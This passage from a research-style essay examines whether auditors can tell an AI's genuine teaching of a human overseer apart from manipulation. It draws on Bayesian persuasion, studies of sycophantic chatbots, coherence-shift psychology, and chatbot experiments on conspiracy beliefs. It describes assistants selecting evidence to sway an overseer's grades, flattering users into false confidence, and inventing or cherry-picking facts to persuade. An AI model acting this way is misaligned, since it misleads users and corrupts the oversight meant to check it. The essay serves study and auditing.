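| 10 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 1 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

With thirty reports, the assistant could almost always find three that favor W even if W were false, so the overseer should not have changed her mind at all. She sees the same three reports in every row, so she can't tell which row she is in. An auditor who looks only at her verdicts can't tell either, because honest evidence and selected evidence change the same verdicts by the same amount.

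### Persuading someone who reasons perfectly

Knowing how the assistant chooses its evidence isn't always enough to protect the overseer. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in 2011 with a model they called Bayesian persuasion.

A prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor can design any investigation but must report its result honestly, and the judge knows the design. If the investigation perfectly separated the guilty from the innocent, she would convict 30 people. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, and the judge convicts 60 people.

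The judge reasons correctly. She believes that half of the people she convicts are guilty, and she is right. The prosecutor cannot change her average belief, since 60 defendants with a 50% chance of guilt and 40 with no chance still average 30%. He gains because she has to turn a probability into a yes or a no. An overseer who approves or rejects answers has the same weakness. If she instead graded each answer in proportion to its probability of being good, an assistant whose methods she knew could not raise her average grade this way.

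*Sweet Little Lies* (2026) applies a similar model to an emotional-support chatbot that benefits whenever the user keeps talking. The chatbot always tells distressed users that they are in a bad state. It can also tell this to some users who are fine, as long as the message stays reliable enough for users to act on it.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a longer conversation. Their user starts undecided on a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, the chatbot gives her one piece of information, and she updates her belief by the rules of probability. Sometimes the chatbot picks whatever best supports the opinion she just stated. An early doubt can then bring her more reasons for doubt until she is sure of something false, even though the chatbot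 has no view of its own to promote.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each level of this flattery and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the false answer. They then tried two remedies: restricting the chatbot to true information and making the user aware that it might be flattering her. Each remedy made false confidence less common, but even with both in place, it was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot once the chatbot flattered her in at least 20% of its replies. For the user who knew about flattery, the truthful chatbot was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because flattery is harder to detect when the chatbot selects true facts than when it invents false ones.

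A chatbot that misleads only with true statements is an extreme case. Among the 3,563 persuasive conversations in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), only 1.4% contained misleading statements but no false ones. The simulated user also considers only one question, so the simulation does not directly measure whether a change of mind spreads to her other beliefs. But if she reasons perfectly, every belief that depends on her answer must change with it.

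Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, proved a related result and tested it on people. If a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis and she treats them as a fair sample, she becomes more and more confident in that hypothesis. Averaged over many users, however, each hypothesis ends up exactly as probable as it was at the start, so the group gets no closer to the truth even though every user feels that she is learning.

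In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers from examples a chatbot gave them, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. When the chatbot gave random examples that followed the rule, 29.5% of people discovered it. When the chatbot was told to choose examples that fitted both the rule and the person's guess, 8.4% discovered it, and when it behaved as it ordinarily does, 5.9% did. Its ordinary behavior also inflated people's confidence about as much as deliberate flattery did. The examples that fitted people's guesses all followed the rule, and they misled people only because of how the chatbot had chosen them.

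### Coherent values that someone else implanted

The wish principle is partly a value, and philosophers ask a similar question about values. An autonomous person governs herself, which seems to require that the values she acts on are her own. In *A coherence theory of autonomy* (1993), Ekstrom argues that a preference is a person's own when it fits with her other preferences and with what she accepts as true. This explains why a sudden craving or a desire planted by a hypnotist can feel alien to her.

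In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele described a case that causes trouble for any theory of this kind. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who adopted her values over many years and has thought about them carefully. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers study Ann and give Beth the same values overnight, without her knowledge. When Beth wakes up, she wants to work all day, and when she thinks this desire over, she wholeheartedly approves of it.

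Beth's values now fit together as well as Ann's do. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth is not, so whether a value is someone's own must depend on how she acquired it as well as how it fits with her other attitudes. On his view, the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes the relevant capacities as the abilities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values.

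Some philosophers reject the appeal to history. Harry Frankfurt held that autonomy depends on whether a person identifies with her desires now, whatever caused them. Nobody chooses the upbringing that gave them their first values, so if outside causes ruled out autonomy, nobody would be autonomous. Someone who defends the appeal to history can answer that Beth had a fully developed capacity for critical reflection that was bypassed, while a small child has little such capacity to bypass. This answer is plausible for Beth, but it doesn't settle the many cases between raising a child and brainwashing an adult.

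Mele's case is especially problematic for the coherence heuristic. A single planted desire would have clashed with the rest of Beth's values and been easy to notice. The brainwashers avoided this by replacing all of her values. An auditor who compared her with a snapshot of the old Beth would find a broad and coherent change, and would classify it as learning if they relied on the heuristic.

The auditor could also ask how the change came about, but a history of the overseer's own thinking may not reveal the problem. The overseer who saw three selected reports read them carefully and drew the right conclusion from what she had, and nobody bypassed her capacity to reason. The auditor would have to trace how the reports reached her and learn how many the assistant had left out.

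## Can a person's judgments shift together without new evidence?

Tracing how the evidence reached an overseer helps only if evidence caused the change. Psychologists have found that a person's judgments can also shift together because she is trying to make sense of a complicated case, even if nobody misleads her. Her opinions on largely unrelated points start to align with the conclusion she is beginning to favor.

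### How a network of judgments settles

Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, trace this idea to theories of cognitive consistency from the 1940s and 1950s. Fritz Heider argued that beliefs that fit together form stable structures, while beliefs that clash create pressure to change. In 1968 Milton Rosenberg compared a person's attitudes to metal disks on a floor, tied together with strings so that lifting one lifts others. The early theories mostly dealt with two or three beliefs at a time. In the 1990s, researchers replaced them with computer models of constraint satisfaction, which can handle many more. A constraint is a link between two judgments that support each other or compete, and the model adjusts all the judgments until they fit the links as well as they can.

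*Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999) describes a fictional lawsuit. Jack Smith, an investor, posts a gloomy message about a software company, Quest, on an online bulletin board. Quest's share price collapses, the company goes bankrupt, and it sues him for libel. Quest argues that Smith acted out of malice, that his message caused the collapse, and that the internet is like a newspaper, which libel law covers. Smith argues that the internet is more like a telephone system, which libel law does not cover.

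Suppose a judge in this case rates each claim from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). She has heard something bad about Smith's past, so she starts at 4.5 on malice and at 0 on everything else. Her judgments then adjust in rounds:

1. The verdict becomes 40% of the total for the four claims, with the telephone comparison counted negatively because it helps Smith.
2. Each claim becomes its starting value plus 40% of the verdict, or minus 40% for the telephone comparison.

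| Judgment | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith acted out of malice | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| His message caused the collapse | 0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| The internet is like a newspaper | 0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| The internet is like a telephone system | 0 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Quest should win | 0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

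The verdict doesn't stop at 1.8, because support also runs from conclusions back to reasons. A slight lean toward Quest makes the newspaper comparison look a little better and the telephone comparison a little worse, and both changes push the verdict further toward Quest. Each round adds less than the one before, until the network settles. By then the judge believes that the internet resembles a newspaper, though she has learned only something about Smith's character.

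Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, give a formula for the coherence of such a network. For every linked pair, multiply the two values by the strength of the link, then add up the results:

coherence = Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two judgments, and wᵢⱼ is the link between them (0.4, or −0.4 for the telephone comparison). The judge's network starts at 0 and settles at 25. In published models, rival conclusions also suppress each other, so a small early advantage for one conclusion can grow into strong support for it.

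### Ratings that move toward a verdict

Holyoak and Simon tested whether people reason like this. In their first experiment, 54 students rated statements about unrelated situations on a scale from −5 to 5. For example, they read about an investor who had criticized some other company and rated whether he was being vindictive. A few minutes later they read the Quest case, in which each side's arguments raised the same questions. They gave a verdict and rated the arguments again.

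The main analysis covers 48 students and excludes six who changed sides partway through. The case was close, with 26 finding for Quest and 22 for Smith, but three-quarters of the students chose one of the top two confidence levels. Holyoak and Simon scored each student's ratings on six disputed points so that positive numbers favored Quest. Before reading the case, students who later found for Quest averaged 0.37, and those who later found for Smith averaged −0.20. Afterwards, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56.

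The ratings also became more correlated with each other. The six points and the verdict form 21 pairs. Only two pairs had a significantly positive correlation before the students read the case, and 20 did afterwards. Psychologists call this kind of change a coherence shift.

The students had read new arguments in between, so some change was reasonable. But they had all read the same arguments and the two groups moved in opposite directions, which evidence alone doesn't explain. Holyoak and Simon suggest that, for some students, the shift started from one earlier opinion, since those who later sided with Quest had been much more favorable to regulating the internet.

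An average can hide coherence shifts. Across all 48 students, the average score went from about 0.11 to 0.05 because shifts toward Quest and Smith canceled out. An auditor who compares an exposed overseer with the average of several unexposed ones could therefore conclude that unexposed people barely change, even though each of them has changed a good deal.

Leon Festinger, who developed the theory of cognitive dissonance, thought that people make their beliefs consistent only after they have decided. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling before giving a verdict, and asked them only which way they were leaning. These students' ratings had already shifted by then, and did not shift significantly further after the final verdict. According to Simon and colleagues (2004), coherence shifts also appear when researchers tell people to delay a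 decision, memorize a case or just understand it. So an overseer's judgments may become more consistent with each other while she is still reading, before she has graded anything.

People don't seem to notice the shift either. In a second experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall the ratings they had given two weeks earlier. Smith supporters had averaged −0.30 but remembered −1.32, close to the −1.03 they gave after the verdict. With only 18 students, this result could be chance (p = .07), but Simon and Read report that later studies found the same even when researchers paid people to remember accurately. An auditor therefore needs ratings recorded at the time, because an overseer who describes her earlier views from memory will probably describe her current ones.

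### Changing one fact about the defendant

In the first experiment, the students chose their own verdicts, so cause and effect are hard to separate. In a third experiment, Holyoak and Simon varied one part of the case themselves. Half of the 64 students read that Smith had a history of honest, constructive criticism of companies he invested in, and the other half read that he had a history of harming and libeling them.

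The bad history made Quest's case look stronger on almost every issue. Among students who read it, 78% found for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read the good history. They were also more likely to think that Smith's message was unfounded, that it had caused the collapse and that he had broken a company regulation. His history has some bearing on these points, since a man who has spread false rumors before may well have done it again, but it has none on whether the internet is like a newspaper. Ratings of the two comparisons differed in the predicted direction, as did ratings of free speech, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own (p = .12 and p = .28).

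So this experiment gives weaker evidence than the first that coherence spreads to logically unrelated points. In the first experiment, the link between the comparisons and the verdict was very clear. Students who chose Quest shifted strongly toward the newspaper comparison, and those who chose Smith shifted toward the telephone comparison.

### Assigned verdicts and background beliefs

*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, a 2004 article by Dan Simon, Chadwick Snow and Stephen Read, reports five studies using a complex legal case. The fifth directly tested whether conclusions change people's view of the evidence by assigning each participant a verdict. The assigned verdict strongly affected how participants rated the evidence. In another study, people who changed their preferred verdict partway through also changed their view of the facts to match. If overseers behave the same way,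 a system could influence many of an overseer's judgments just by getting her to argue for one conclusion.

The case concerned an employee accused of theft. The evidence against him included his paying off a credit card debt soon after the theft. He said the money came from his sister, who was repaying a loan he had made to her flower store, and that he couldn't prove it because the flower business runs on cash. When the researchers added DNA evidence against him, participants changed their minds about the eyewitness, the alibi, and even whether flower businesses usually deal in cash.

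Some of this is good reasoning. If DNA places the suspect at the scene, an eyewitness who picked him out is more likely to have been right, and his story about the loan is more likely to be a lie. A careful juror might also become slightly less sure how the flower trade works, if the suspect's word was her only evidence. But the DNA is almost no evidence of how accurate eyewitnesses are in general, and Simon and Read report that beliefs about this shifted too.

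*Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning* (Read, Snow and Simon, 2003) describes two earlier studies in which the same three researchers had measured background beliefs. In one, 334 people decided whether a man was guilty of murdering a security guard. Their ratings of the facts moved toward their verdict. Their general beliefs, such as those about how well people can identify someone they have seen only once or twice, moved the same way, less strongly but still clearly.

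In the other study, 183 people read about a dating couple and decided whether to spend $50 on a necklace as an engagement gift, a purchase that would imply they expected a marriage. Their ratings of the facts shifted in the same way, but there was no sign that their general beliefs about relationships did. So whether the shift spreads to background beliefs depends on the case. Perhaps people hold firmer views about relationships than about eyewitnesses, though the study didn't test this.

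### A coherent result can come from good or bad reasoning

Simon and Read use these findings to explain many well-known biases, including confirmation bias and the halo effect. They think fitting judgments together is automatic and mostly useful, and that people could hardly make sense of complicated situations without it. It goes wrong when the network contains a strong influence that should not count, such as sympathy for one side or a wish for a particular result.

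An old study illustrates the difference. People read about Bob, who thinks Jim is stupid and a bore. Bob reads some poems he loves, then discovers that Jim wrote them. Asked what Bob would do next, 46% of people said he would think better of Jim, and 29% said he would think less of the poems. Both answers make Bob's beliefs coherent again. The first is a sensible response to new information about Jim, but the second is a mistake, because who wrote a poem has no effect on how good it is.

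An auditor who saw only that Bob's opinions now fit together could not tell which of these had happened. Knowing which opinion had changed would help. If Bob lowered his ratings of the poems when the only new information was about their author, the auditor would have good reason to be suspicious.

Sympathy can have similar effects. Simon and Read describe a case in which a university has to decide whether a student cheated on an exam. Some participants learned that a drunk driver had killed the student's brother. They became more likely to think she was innocent, and they read the evidence more favorably. The coherence shift extended to their views on whether professors are generally gullible. A computer model of the case produced values that correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings. This fit is fairly good, but it is less impressive than a prediction made in advance, because researchers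 who build such a model decide which judgments to link.

In *Cognitive and Cue-Related Determinants for the Existence and Strength of Coherence Shifts*, Scharf, Forst and colleagues used a simulation to make predictions in advance. They asked people to choose between vacation destinations using forecasts from several weather apps, and to rate how trustworthy each app was before and after each choice. In their preliminary results, ratings did not shift for apps whose forecasts favored neither destination, and they shifted more for apps that people had trusted less at the start. Asking people to deliberate made no difference to the shifts.

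If this holds for overseers, the usual negative controls will not detect a coherence shift. The explanation of how to read a thermometer favors neither side of any argument, so its grade should stay the same while the grades on disputed items move together. The result also suggests that overseers will shift most on the judgments they are least sure about.

### Does the order of cases change people's principles?

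People may adopt a principle because it fits verdicts they have just given, and those verdicts can depend on something as trivial as the order of the questions. So a change that follows one principle, which the coherence heuristic counts as a sign of learning, may occur without learning.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) studied this with versions of the trolley problem. In each version, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Drop is like Push, except that a lever drops the victim onto the track, so nobody has to touch him. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to use a person's death as a means of saving others than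 to cause it as a side effect, so Push and Drop are worse than Switch under that doctrine.

The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read Switch and one of the other two cases, in random order, and rated how good or bad the action was. Later they said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect. The table also includes a result from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study (2012).

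| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants who rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| All participants who rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophers who endorsed double effect, 2012 | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers who endorsed double effect, 2015 | 59% | 62% |
| Non-philosophers who endorsed double effect, 2015 | 51% | 58% |

Order has a large effect on the verdicts. People who had just condemned pushing the hiker tended to judge the switch case more harshly than did people who considered it first.

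In the 2012 study, the philosophers appeared to base their principles on their verdicts. Those who saw Switch first were more likely to judge the cases differently and to endorse a doctrine that distinguishes them. This effect was absent in the 2015 study. In both studies, non-philosophers shifted in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman have no explanation for that.

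The 2012 results for other principles were also mixed. Order affected philosophers' views on moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely, but not their views on whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. For non-philosophers, it was the other way around.

The 2015 study contains better evidence that verdicts can affect principles. Push and Drop are equivalent under the doctrine of double effect, since both use the victim as a means, but people find Push worse because it involves physical contact. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who had read Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had read Drop. Some who read Push seem to have used the doctrine to justify their reaction to the physical contact. Philosophers showed a smaller difference in the same direction (63% and 57%), which could be chance.

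Philosophers who think training makes their judgments about such cases more reliable could object that the 2012 study included people with no special knowledge of these problems or no settled view, or that participants answered too quickly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the 2015 study to test these objections. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the effect of order was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem or had stable opinions about it. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second.

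Another possible reply is that people learn something from the first case that is relevant to the second. Someone who has thought about pushing the hiker may notice a moral objection to pulling the switch that she would otherwise have missed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that order effects might be rational in some way. But both groups had read both cases by the end, so any lesson from either case should have been available to everyone.

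An auditor can draw a firm conclusion about verdicts but only a tentative one about principles. Shuffling the items between tests, as in the audit described earlier, can itself change moral verdicts, so the auditor should use several orders and give the comparison overseer the same ones.

### Defending an answer one never gave

People can also argue for a position because they mistakenly believe they already hold it. In choice blindness research, experimenters secretly replace what a person chose with something else and see whether she notices.

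In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a survey of 12 moral statements on a clipboard. Some rated general principles, such as whether it can be permissible to do something that might harm the innocent. Others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned over the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper came off onto the back of the clipboard, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that email monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

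The experimenter then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had changed in this way. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters agreed on which side they were taking.

Hall and colleagues had expected people to miss more reversals of abstract principles than of specific issues, but found no reliable difference. People noticed 44.4% of reversed principles and 50.0% of reversed issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. They missed fewer reversals when their opinions were strong, but still missed nearly a third when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral views in general noticed no more reversals than others did.

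Some people may have noticed but been too polite to object. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by making corrections easy and by asking several times afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. An auditor should keep the snapshot where the system under test cannot change it, because an overseer who sees a false record of her earlier verdicts may start defending the verdicts in that record.

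The study did not measure whether a reversed answer affected people's other moral judgments, since nobody rated the remaining statements again. A 2013 follow-up by the same group came closer to testing this. During a Swedish election campaign, the researchers reversed people's answers about issues that divided the left and right coalitions, showed them a summary that placed them in the opposite camp, and asked again how they planned to vote. People noticed no more than 22% of the reversals, and some changed their voting intentions. But a voting intention is partly a summary of views on those same issues, so the change reached only a closely related judgment.

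### Change that misses its target

The coherence heuristic assumes that a change starts with the items the exposure was about and may then spread. Sometimes it skips them. In 2015 the psychologists Tina Glaser, Gerd Bohner and colleagues proposed the term lateral attitude change for changes in attitudes related to the one that a message addresses. It takes two forms:

- In generalization, the attitude that the message addresses changes, and related attitudes change with it.
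- In displacement, related attitudes change, but the attitude that the message addresses does not.

Bustos and colleagues found generalization when their coffee messages affected ratings of chocolate. A 1997 study by Eusebio Alvaro and William Crano found a well-known example of displacement. Students read an argument against allowing gay people to serve in the military, supposedly from a minority of students at their own university. Their opinions about military service did not change, but their opinions about gun control became more conservative. The two attitudes tended to go together, although the students saw no connection between them.

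Crano argues that people do not want to side openly with a minority, but they listen politely to members of their own group without arguing back. The message still affects them where they are not on guard against it. Something similar could happen when a person notices that someone is trying to persuade her.

Suppose the medical overseer realizes that the model keeps telling her stories about patients who want to leave hospital early. She decides not to let them influence her, and her grades for answers about leaving hospital stay the same. But without noticing, she now sides more often with patients who ask for unnecessary antibiotics. An auditor who tests only answers about leaving hospital will find no change and conclude that the model had no effect on her.

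The coherence heuristic is also unclear about displacement, because its rules cover only change that stays on the exposed items and change that reaches beyond them. Auditors can fix this by including items under the same principle in every audit, even when the grades on the exposed items look stable.

### How a shift weakens with distance

Holyoak and Simon's third experiment also measured how far a shift in judgments spreads. After the Quest case, the students judged a dispute over bonuses at Infoscience, another company, which ran an online bulletin board. One side compared Infoscience to the local newspaper and the other compared it to the local telephone company, which linked the dispute to the Quest case. The students also decided whether the company's profits were due to its employees or to a new computer system.

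The differences between students who had read Smith's bad history and those who had read his good history became smaller with each step:

| Judgment | Difference between the groups, on a scale from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Smith's motive | 4.6 |
| The other disputed points in the Quest case, on average | 1.6 |
| Who deserved credit for Infoscience's profits | 0.7 |

The last difference was statistically significant, even though Smith's history has nothing to do with Infoscience's profits. The effect on the Infoscience verdict was not significant. In the bad-history group, 66% of students supported the side that used the newspaper comparison, compared with 50% in the good-history group, a gap that could be chance with 64 students. Simon and Read say this experiment shows that coherence spread throughout the second case. They rely on a statistical model of the whole chain of judgments, which is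 less direct evidence than a comparison of the two groups.

A gradual decline like this doesn't distinguish a coherence shift from learning, because real evidence also has less effect on judgments it is less relevant to. Which judgments change is more informative, since evidence should affect the judgments it bears on, while a coherence shift affects whichever judgments happen to be on the same side of the dispute.

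An auditor can use this difference by adding items that share a side with the exposure but have no logical connection to it. Suppose the medical overseer compares answers from two doctors and learns that one of them has often been rude to patients. She might reasonably lower her grade for his bedside manner. If she also lowers her grade for his drug-dose calculation, which is correct and which she can check, her judgments are moving together for a reason unrelated to evidence. In the four-part scheme described earlier, the dose calculation would have been a negative control, and subtracting its change would have hidden part of the problem. The auditor should keep such items separate and use controls that favor neither doctor.

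## Does false persuasion spread as widely as true persuasion?

If the coherence heuristic is right, persuading someone of a falsehood should change fewer of her other beliefs than persuading her of a truth. Psychologists have come close to testing this by having chatbots argue with people about conspiracy theories.

### Talking people out of one conspiracy theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 774 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described their theory and the evidence for it, and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, over about eight minutes. For 60% of participants, chosen at random, the researchers told the model to argue against the theory. The rest talked with it about something unrelated,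 such as firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs.

Belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more among people who heard arguments against it than in the comparison group. Belief had not risen again when the researchers followed up two months later.

The participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation, including the claims that NASA staged the moon landings and that the British royal family had Princess Diana killed. Costello and colleagues left out any theory that matched the one a person had discussed, so the remaining ratings measure spillover, meaning change in beliefs that the persuader did not address.

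| Average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Chatbot argued against one theory | Unrelated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All theories the person had not discussed | −3.05 | +1.64 |
| Only those she had believed at the start | −9.39 | −3.32 |

The spillover across all the undiscussed theories was about 4.7 points, a little over a quarter of the effect on the discussed theory. It was about 6 points among the theories people had believed. The comparison group's ratings of such theories also fell, probably because some had been high by chance. Two months later, people who had heard the arguments still rated the undiscussed theories 2.46 points lower than they had at the start.

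Taken alone, this looks like good support for the heuristic. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. People heard accurate evidence, changed their minds, and became more skeptical of other false theories.

But evidence about one theory has little bearing on most others. Someone who learns how investigators traced the bullets that killed President Kennedy has learned nothing about Princess Diana's car crash. The spillover is learning only if people picked up something more general, such as how to check a suspicious claim. They may instead have come to trust official accounts more, whether or not those accounts deserve it.

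Costello and colleagues also asked participants about three conspiracies that really happened, including one involving the tobacco industry. Someone who has become better at weighing evidence should still believe in these. The researchers subtracted each person's belief in the false theories from their belief in the true ones. This gap grew by 1.46 points more in the group that heard arguments, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 2.95).

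Belief in the false theories fell by about 4.7 points relative to the comparison group, but the gap between belief in the true and false theories grew by only 1.46 points, which implies that belief in the true ones fell by roughly 3. This estimate is rough because the two numbers come from different analyses. It suggests that much of the spillover was a general loss of suspicion. Another explanation, from Costello and colleagues, is that people may have answered the true items much like the false ones because they saw them all in a single block.

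Spillover of less than half a point on a ten-point scale would also be too small to notice in an audit of one overseer. The researchers could detect it only by averaging over hundreds of people.

### Weaker spillover after breaking news

A later study, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), found less consistent results. It used similar conversations in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, people's belief in their own theory about the shooting fell by about 7 points more after a chatbot argued against it than after a debate about cats and dogs.

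The researchers surveyed 270 of the same people about the second attempt on Trump's life, which came two months after the first. Those who had heard the chatbot's arguments were less likely to expect the truth to stay hidden, with about half the odds of the other participants.

The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger, with 872 people, but its results were weaker. A month after the conversations, the chatbot's arguments had made almost no difference to participants' suspicions about a recent shooting at a church in Michigan (−0.46 points, 95% confidence interval −3.30 to 2.37). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but after the researchers adjusted for which participants had come back, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and could have been chance.

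Costello and colleagues also found that about 19% of the immediate change in a person's belief about the Kirk killing appeared a month later in their belief in other popular theories, and 12% in their belief about the church shooting. These percentages did not differ significantly between people who had argued with the chatbot and people who had only read a list of facts or talked about pets. The comparison is imprecise because beliefs changed much less in the last two groups, but it provides no evidence that a change spreads further when good arguments caused it.

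### Persuading people in both directions

All of these conversations were meant to bring people closer to the truth, so they provide evidence about only one side of the inequality behind the heuristic. Four further experiments, with 3,996 Americans, provide some evidence about the other. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part. A chatbot then argued that the theory was either false or true, and participants rated it again.

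In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was further trained to refuse as little as possible. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against the theory and rose by 13.7 points when it argued for it. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o with 814 people. Neither experiment showed a clear difference in size between the two effects.

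The researchers also gave people a questionnaire about conspiracies in general before and after the conversation. Scores fell among people the chatbot had argued out of a theory and rose among those it had argued into one.

So false persuasion can change beliefs that the persuader did not address, in ways that fit the false belief. An auditor using the coherence heuristic would conclude that both groups had learned something. It is harder to say whether false persuasion spreads as far as true persuasion.

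The experiments had no control group that talked about something unrelated. In the 2024 study, belief in undiscussed theories rose by 1.64 points without any persuasion. If the same drift occurred here and the real spillover was 3 points in each direction, the researchers would have seen belief rise by 4.6 points after false persuasion and fall by 1.4 after true persuasion. False persuasion would then have appeared to spread more than three times as far.

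The questionnaire is also imprecise because it uses general statements about secret plots and doesn't cover other specific events. A person who believes NASA staged the moon landings has good reason to conclude that governments sometimes deceive the public on a huge scale. Her score would rise because she had drawn a sensible conclusion from a false belief, but it can't show whether she now also doubts the official account of Princess Diana's death.

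The participants were undecided, and it may be easier to change the general outlook of people without a firm view. Spillover was a secondary outcome, and the researchers measured it immediately after the conversation. Waiting two months, as the 2024 study did, would have been unethical because it would have left people with false beliefs. So nobody knows whether the spillover from false persuasion lasts that long.

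Some people named theories that are still in dispute, such as the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so arguing against a conspiracy theory doesn't always mean arguing for the truth.

### Large changes and public statements

Shifts of 40 points or more were twice as common when the chatbot argued against the theory (16% of people) as when it argued for it (8%). The average shifts were similar, so true persuasion must also have produced fewer moderate shifts.

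An auditor who saw a shift this large would have a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of true persuasion. If she had thought true and false persuasion equally likely, she should now put the probability of true persuasion at 67%. A smaller shift would be almost no evidence either way, since its Bayes factor is 0.91 (84% divided by 92%). But the heuristic is about how many other beliefs moved along with the first, and this evidence comes only from how far one belief moved.

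The fourth experiment found a difference that looks more like spread. It tested whether changes in belief affected what people were willing to say in public. Before and after the conversation, 1,272 people wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it, but nobody posted anything. The chatbots were newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

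Claude, Gemini and Grok usually argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, and they changed people's private beliefs by 16 to 25 points in both directions. But the proportion of people willing to publicly share a post supporting a theory fell by about 24 percentage points after conversations against it. After conversations in favor of one, it rose by only 4 to 9 points with these three models, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

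The difference was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved toward the chatbot's side, so it probably has a cause other than the one the coherence heuristic would suggest, that false beliefs stay more isolated than true ones. The researchers suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing false stories can damage their reputation. An overseer who grades answers privately has less reason to be careful, so her grades may follow the pattern of the private ratings more than that of the posts.

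### Misleading people with true claims

The third experiment, with 818 people, repeated the second, except that the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This left true persuasion about as strong as before, at 11.2 points, but cut false persuasion to 4.8.

Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the chatbot did not really try to promote the theory. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the chatbot had often begun presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in this group fell by 14.4 points. Where the chatbot did argue for the theory, belief still rose by about 8 points, a little over half the effect in the first experiment.

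A set of true claims can support a false conclusion. For example, a chatbot arguing that the moon landing was faked could accurately say that the American flag seems to wave in the film, that the sky in the photographs contains no stars, and that NASA erased its original tapes of the broadcast. It would only have to leave out that a rod held the flag up and the astronauts had just moved it, that a camera set for bright sunlight doesn't capture stars, and that other recordings of the broadcast survive.

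Most of what GPT-4o said in favor of conspiracy theories was true, even without the accuracy instruction, although most of what Gemini and Grok said in favor of them in the fourth experiment was false. In the quarter of GPT-4o's conversations promoting a theory that had the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. An auditor who fact-checked each claim separately would have found little wrong with many of these conversations. She would also need to know what the chatbot had left out, as with the selected medical reports discussed earlier.

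The accuracy instruction probably also reduced spillover, because people's beliefs changed less. But that would not help an auditor much, because an overseer who has changed her mind only a little, and whose other verdicts have barely changed, may have learned something minor or may have heard a misleading selection of facts.

### Evidence that only looks like evidence

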